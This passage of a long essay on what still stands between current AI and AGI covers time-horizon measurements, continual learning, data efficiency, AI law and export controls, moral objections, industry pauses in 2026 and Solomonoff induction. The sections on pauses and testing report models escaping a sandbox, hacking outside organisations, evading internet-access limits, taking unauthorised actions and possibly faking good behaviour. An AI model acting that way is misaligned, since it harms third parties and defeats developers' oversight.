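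Progress has nevertheless been fast. By May 2026 METR's measurement for the strongest model had reached 16 hours, the limit above which METR considered its estimates unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. The UK's AI Security Institute found in the same month that 80% horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would take a little over a year to reach four hours.

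The evidence so far favors the engineering view, though METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Whether Karpathy's estimate is right depends on how the time horizons grow at success rates above 80%. If the 90% and 99% horizons also double every few months, he is too pessimistic. If the 50% horizon reaches weeks while the 99% horizon stays at minutes, more testing and practice are not making the systems as dependable as people, and the laboratories would need to find out what would.

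### Continual learning

A language model with fixed weights cannot learn a job by doing it. Training it further causes forgetting, because the network uses the same weights for many things, and a correction that teaches it a new fact also disturbs facts it learned earlier.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley tested a way to avoid this in October 2025. They replaced one part of the network with a memory layer, a table that can have a million or more slots. Each word uses only a few dozen of them. To teach the model a fact, their method changes the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does, and leaves every other weight unchanged. Ordinary text often uses the slots that store general knowledge, so the method mostly avoids them.

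They taught a small model, with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 answers to trivia questions, then tested it on separate questions to see how much it had forgotten. Ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights, reduced its score on the test by 89%. A popular alternative called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Using the memory layer reduced it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

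This is a large improvement from a fairly simple change to existing methods. But an employee learns much more than 1,000 facts. If each round of 1,000 facts lowered the score by 11%, ten rounds would leave 0.89¹⁰ = 31% of the original score. Trivia is also easier to store in separate slots than a skill such as negotiating, which draws on much of what a person knows.

The other way for a model to remember is to keep written notes. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write manuals about the ARC-AGI-3 games it played. On its first attempt at the 25 public games, it completed 180 of 183 levels in 9,422 actions. In two of three later attempts with the manuals, it completed every level with 16% to 24% fewer actions. The other attempt was also shorter but got stuck on four levels. Bedi then gave the manuals to another company's model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored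 96.4% on its second attempt.

The manuals transferred knowledge between models that share no weights, as textbooks do between people. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the manuals helped Gemini, because Gemini never played without them. Every attempt also used the same games, so a good manual could be little more than a list of solutions. A real test of learning would be whether notes on 25 games help a model play a twenty-sixth. Bedi runs the experiment on software from Agno, which publishes the results and sells tools for building such systems.

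The model also has to reread the notes at the start of each session, and it can use only what it or a person thought worth writing down. Some knowledge can't be fully written down, such as how an experienced nurse can tell that a patient looks wrong.

The evidence on continual learning is more mixed than the evidence on novel problems or reliability. In experiments, engineers have reduced forgetting and used notes to replace some learning, but neither approach has produced a system that becomes good at a job by doing it. Someone could settle the question by putting a model to work in one company for six months and comparing its progress with a new employee's. If the model kept up through notes, small changes to its weights, or both, Khoja and Hiscott would be wrong to expect that a breakthrough is necessary. They would be right if its progress stopped after a few weeks, or if forgetting remained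 as bad in large models as in small ones.

### Data efficiency

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The extra information most children get from sight can't account for most of the difference, because blind children learn language well too.

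Games show the same inefficiency without the complication of other senses. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II after studying human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A human who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so the program needed at least 2,500 times as much. The essay also mentions that some leading players suspect AlphaStar's results stopped improving because its weights stayed fixed while opponents who met it repeatedly learned its weaknesses.

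Researchers have made some progress in training language models on less text. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the winning design did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension, so a network can evidently learn the structure of English from about as many words as a child hears. That is too little text for it to learn the facts a commercial model can reproduce, which children don't know either.

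Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked in 2025 how well a language model could be trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. A network trained on the same text too many times memorises it and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim's team prevented this with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and found that the best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, because the networks make partly different mistakes. Combined with larger networks, these changes matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data.

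All of these techniques were already well known, so this is an engineering success. But a fivefold saving is small compared with the gap. It would have to be repeated about seven times to make up a factor of 100,000, and averaging more networks helps less each time.

Building knowledge of the problem into the network saves much more data but makes the network less general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, designed around the two-dimensional layout of the puzzles. It trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, for a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, and it can't do anything else. Sutton warned about this pattern. The head start that evolution gave children is useful for far more tasks, but nobody knows how to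 copy it.

Data efficiency is therefore the gap most likely to reflect a missing principle, but it is less clear that AGI requires closing it. The inefficiency arises only once, during training, after which a laboratory can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. The trained model may learn quickly despite its slow training, as Astra did when it worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. The inefficiency does the most harm in work that leaves few records, such as the psychotherapy and private negotiations that the essay mentions. If a model with ordinary training could become a competent therapist after watching as many sessions as a human trainee does, its builders could ignore the 100,000-fold difference. If it still needed thousands of times as many, they would have to discover how people learn from so few.

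## How far law limits the building of AGI

As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor American law requires a company to get a licence before trying to close the remaining gaps with a longer training run. Most of the rules concern what developers publish, report or sell. Other laws affect training indirectly, through the supply of chips, electricity and text.

### The European Union's AI Act

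The Act sorts models by training compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk, which roughly means it could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as this second threshold. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold.

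Some duties begin before training. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and tells developers to estimate the total compute beforehand. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. With twice as much text, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission but could start training without waiting for a reply.

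artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the duty to reduce systemic risks, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release. The most demanding wording is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable. Taken literally, this could stop a training run. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. If a model fails them, the code tells the company to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on. It does not mention halting a run that is already under way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

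The Act also exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that built an AGI and used it only in its own laboratories would therefore have a fair argument that the Act did not apply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

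The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

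The Act's other rules have little to do with training. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules govern uses such as recruitment and medical devices, so the delay does not affect a laboratory training a general model.

### American states and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must apply the framework when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law sets no test that a model must pass before training continues. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary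 of their training data.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would still have let a developer train a model of any size once these measures were in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

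The federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord's text, as given in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers monitoring "during training and deployment". But the accord creates no common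 government auditor or single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company largely decides how strict its checks are.

| | Compute threshold | Before training | During training | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate compute and notify the Commission | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
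| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents and risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | None | Nothing | Monitor capabilities and alignment, with outside audits | None |

### The suspension of Fable 5

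On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

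The U.S. Commerce Department imposed the export controls under a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen this technique used to find only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had already argued in its statement on the day of the order that applying the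 same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

The government began lifting the suspension on 26 June, when it cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations and, according to Tech Policy Press, for Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers started getting Fable 5 back on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after about 19 days without it. If the whole industry had stopped adding compute for that long, it would have ended up with about 7% less than otherwise, assuming the recent fourfold yearly growth. The order stopped one company from distributing two finished models, so its effect on progress towards AGI must have been far smaller.

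It did show how quickly the government could do more. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export. Without any new law about AI, the government could order a laboratory to keep foreign staff away from an unreleased model. That could badly disrupt the model's training, because the leading laboratories employ many researchers from abroad.

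### Chips, electricity and books

Export controls on chips have lasted much longer. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run AI models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites commentators who described the aim as "choking off" advanced AI development there. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

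DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model that year on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. The run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4 seven months later. V3 was competitive with much more expensive American models when it appeared, so better methods made up for part of the shortage. It is uncertain how far the controls have set China back. As a rough guide, if compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory with a quarter of its rivals' compute is one year behind them. Trump also moved to loosen the controls in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

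These controls may not delay AGI by much, because they slow Chinese laboratories but not American ones, which have the most compute. They could help American laboratories by leaving more chips for them to buy.

Limits on grid connections affect developers wherever they build. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. They lose some hours of operation in a bad year. A pause on new connections, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, could be more serious, because a data centre that opens a year late misses a year of growth. But developers can often avoid the delay. xAI ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. After Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2021, companies could still build in other countries.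 Local limits restrict the building of AGI only if many places adopt them at once.

Copyright law could have restricted training data much more than it has. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, so it needed no permission, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But he held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain its models.

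The settlement cost more than the $1 billion that researchers had projected for the largest training run of 2027, but it was a one-time payment for how Anthropic got the books. A duty to pay for training itself could have cost far more. Llama 3's training text was as long as 110 million books of 100,000 words each. At $3,000 a book, it would have cost $330 billion, which is more than Cotra thought any developer would ever spend on a training run. Real licences would be much cheaper, especially for web pages, but copyright would have been a major obstacle at anything near that price.

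European courts may be stricter. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word. The court held that the lyrics were therefore stored in the weights, that this counted as copying, and that the EU's exception for analysing text did not cover it. Developers who face such rulings can buy licences or train models to memorise less, and they can still train on other text.

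### A treaty with a compute limit

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP so that inspectors could monitor them. People could go on using existing models.

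To enforce the limit, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was used. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second at full speed, so they would take two years to reach the limit, or about five at a more realistic 40%. A group could hide a cluster of that size but could not use it to train a large model quickly.

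The draft would also ban research into more efficient methods, because a compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, then in less than six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4's training. A new way of learning could make the limit useless sooner. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty, so a method that learned as efficiently as a person could produce an adult's abilities within the limit.

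The ban on research is the draft treaty's weakest point. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding chips, which are hard to make and need a great deal of power, but people can develop ideas without factories or power stations. To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch what scientists read, write and discuss, which many people would reject even if they supported the limit on training. Others object that the treaty would give up medical and scientific benefits to prevent an unproven danger. A secret programme would also gain a larger advantage if everyone else had stopped. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

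### Whether regulation already slows progress

People who think regulation is already slowing progress can cite other evidence besides the nineteen days without Fable 5. Sales pay for the next training run, so a company that loses a major release also loses money for research. Chinese laboratories have worked with fewer and weaker chips for four years. Developers also have to plan for rules that differ between the EU and American states, and a sudden order like the one in June makes a large investment riskier.

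The record in 2026 suggests that American laboratories have lost little time to regulation so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's powers took effect and had a new flagship model by mid-November. Publishing a framework or notifying the Commission takes lawyers and safety staff, but it uses almost no compute and does not require a laboratory to abandon a promising method. Repealing the reporting laws would not give a laboratory the chips or ideas it lacks. Lifting the chip controls would help Chinese developers much more, but it would bring AGI forward only if they then overtook the Americans or forced them to move faster.

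American law could become stricter. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and voter surveys cited by Uuk suggest that worries about AI and data centres were part of the reason. The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law. Those promises would add audits and board oversight but would not limit how capable a model may become.

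## How far moral objections limit the building of AGI

Even if no law prevents a company from building AGI, the company may decide that it ought to stop, or its staff and the public may press it to. People who object to AGI on moral grounds argue that it could cause a catastrophe, that nobody has agreed to take that risk, or that the systems themselves might suffer. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and nearly all the reasons they gave were about harm.

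### Harm, consent and suffering

Many experts think there is about a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths. But people could also die because AI was delayed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many people. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9.5% should therefore want the delay. If they put the whole risk below 0.4%, the delay could not save enough lives to justify it, unless they also count future generations.

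The argument from consent does not depend on this calculation. A doctor may not enrol a patient in a trial without asking, even if the treatment would probably help. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for going ahead without broad public consent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

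A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Polls like this show that the public has not consented, but the Statement does not specify what would count as consent, or whether people in one country could consent for everyone else. Its ban would also not cover an AGI that only matched people, although such a system might help to build a superintelligence.

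The philosopher Thomas Metzinger is concerned that machines themselves could suffer. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. On his account, a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself, is in states that it experiences as bad, and cannot recognise those states as products of its own processing. There is no accepted theory of consciousness, so a developer could create suffering without noticing. Software is also easy to copy. If a model has a 1% chance of suffering and a company runs a million copies, the expected number of sufferers is 10,000, although either all of the copies would suffer or none would.

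Metzinger's moratorium would stop AGI only if building AGI risked creating consciousness. A developer who is confident that language models feel nothing could claim to comply, and nobody could prove otherwise. A strict ban might also delay the consciousness research that would show when lifting the ban was safe.

### The case for having a theory first

Researchers at MIRI, which drafted the treaty with a compute limit, argue that builders of AGI also need a theory of alignment, which would explain how to make a system reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think companies may well build AGI without one, by training ever larger networks, but that doing so would be wrong.

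Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends this position in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where engineers build powerful rockets but nobody has discovered calculus or the laws of motion. Beth, a mathematician at a research institute, is worried that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even if every part works. A rocket pointed straight at the Moon would miss, because the Moon moves at about a kilometre a second and would travel roughly 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight, about two thirds of its distance from Earth. Alfonso mistakenly thinks the institute is worried about speculation he has heard, that spaceplanes will attack cities or that evil spirits will possess them and turn them against their engineers.

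Beth's team studies an imaginary cannon that fires a ball so fast that it never lands. This simple problem contains the missing idea, though Alfonso can't see what it has to do with the Moon. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount over 7.9 kilometres. Without air resistance, a ball moving at 7.9 kilometres a second would keep falling but never get any closer to the ground, which nobody would have learned from building better engines.

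*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, simplifies the AI problem by assuming an unlimited computer. It argues that if programmers could make that computer reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, they would have done a large share of alignment research. On this view, unlimited computing power would not remove the obstacle. Critics ask which disaster would be prevented by MIRI's mathematics, such as its work on reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner. The essay does not name one, and compares the question to asking what would go wrong on a rocket if nobody had developed calculus.

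The moral part of the argument depends on how bad failure could be. Engineers who lose a rocket can build another, but if a superintelligent system pursued the wrong goal, there might be nobody left to try again. Testing a weak system does not show what a much stronger one will do, and fully testing the strong one could itself cause the disaster. MIRI concludes that builders have a duty to everyone else to understand the system before they switch it on.

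Many developers reply that they can learn to make AI safe by testing real systems. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that machine learning resembles neither rocketry nor computer security. A secure computer has to withstand attackers looking for its one flaw, but a network in training faces no such opponents. He thinks a closer comparison is raising a child, which doesn't require a security expert's habits of mind. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

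The incidents of 2026 give both sides some support. During tests, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' systems. The damage was small, and researchers could study the agents' behaviour in detail. But the tests themselves caused the harm, and in one case the victim detected the intrusion about a week before the developer announced that its own AI was responsible. Testing will be enough if dangerous behaviour always appears first in a mild form, but not if a capable system fakes good behaviour until it is strong enough to stop.

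MIRI's position is also hard to put into practice, because Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares came to regard their own theoretical research as a failure and knew of no promising replacement. If nobody knows how to find the theory, a duty to find it before building AGI amounts to a ban of unknown length. For anyone who accepts that duty, missing theory is a moral obstacle to AGI even if it is not a technical one. But it delays AGI only if the people who build or govern AI accept the duty.

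### From the 2023 letter to the first pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Version 3 of the policy removed this promise in February 2026, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", but concedes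 that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy.

Six months later, both companies paused some training anyway. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return. Axios also mentions *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by people across the leading companies, and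 notes that "pacing" is a milder word than "stopping".

Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose to halt training.

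Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes to concerns OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

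### What has happened since October

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further delays. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, from November to January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of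 new frontier models, and that Amodei calls the delays costly.

| Company and month in 2026 | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | A model escaped its sandbox |
| Anthropic, August | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Models took unauthorised actions during tests |
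| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear | Agents got around limits on their internet access |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that it is still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing the pause, so it did not keep a new flagship model off the market for long.

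These delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate their effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Delaying pretraining by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Lifland calculates, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second milestone is close to AGI by OpenAI's economic definition.

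Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming the requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model whose description of AI research nobody has been able to check.

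Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes that the dangerous level is six generations of models away, which he considers optimistic. Six waits, one for each generation, would then add at most 84 days, and less if researchers made progress with older models while they waited.

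### Restraint, security and competition

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's pause in August followed security failures. A company whose software breaks into other organisations has legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair it, whatever it believes about extinction. The same reasons apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The pauses may also have been acts of conscience, especially for the researchers who raised concerns, but the companies had good reason to pause anyway.

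Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of moral restraint, because the company said that no incident had caused it. But part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft, which also serves the company's commercial interests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a risk to its business. Even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something, because a false disclosure could have brought legal trouble. Anthropic kept releasing other products, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement.

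Competition limits how much restraint a company will show. A laboratory that would prefer everyone to slow down might still keep going, because stopping alone would give its lead to a rival. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI has not proposed a way to enforce them. It suggests setting thresholds by perplexity, which is e raised to the prediction error in the scaling formula, or about 7.2 for Chinchilla. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity would be hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from longer reasoning.

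Amodei applies the argument from competition to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause at once to show China that it was serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it safely could. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would not, competition is not his main reason for continuing. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained why he believes AI can be built safely or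 how he would find out if he was wrong.

Consent and suffering have had much less influence on what the companies do. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and Altman writes that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but neither company has made its training depend on public agreement. In the meantime, Altman expects the "limiters on progress" to be alignment and the ability to monitor AI systems, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If he is right, and companies wait until they can trust their models, a theory that explained how trained systems behave would shorten the wait, though so far companies have waited for weeks and then continued without such a theory.

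## What the existing formal theory of intelligence provides

AGI has had a mathematical framework since 2000, when Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a formal definition of an optimal general agent. In 2007, he and Shane Legg published a corresponding measure of intelligence that applies in principle to any agent. It is less clear whether either helps anyone build an AGI.

### Prediction with every possible program

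AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, and people choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

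Solomonoff made this preference exact. His method uses an idealised computer, the reference machine, whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. It takes every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a continuation is the share of the total weight held by the programs that predict it. If the rule "double k" takes 20 bits and the longer formula takes 50, the first gets 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much weight. If the next number is 58, the method discards the short program because its output no longer matches the data.

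This method has a guaranteed limit on its expected total error if some program describes the true source of the data. If that program is K bits long, it is on the list with a weight of 2^−K, so the method always gives the actual data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true source gives them. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses this to prove that the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities, over all time, is at most K × ln 2. For a source of 100 bits, that limit is about 69, so the predicted probabilities can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 6,900 times on average, even if the data go on for ever.

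No real computer can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and the halting problem means no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody could complete the list.

### From prediction to action

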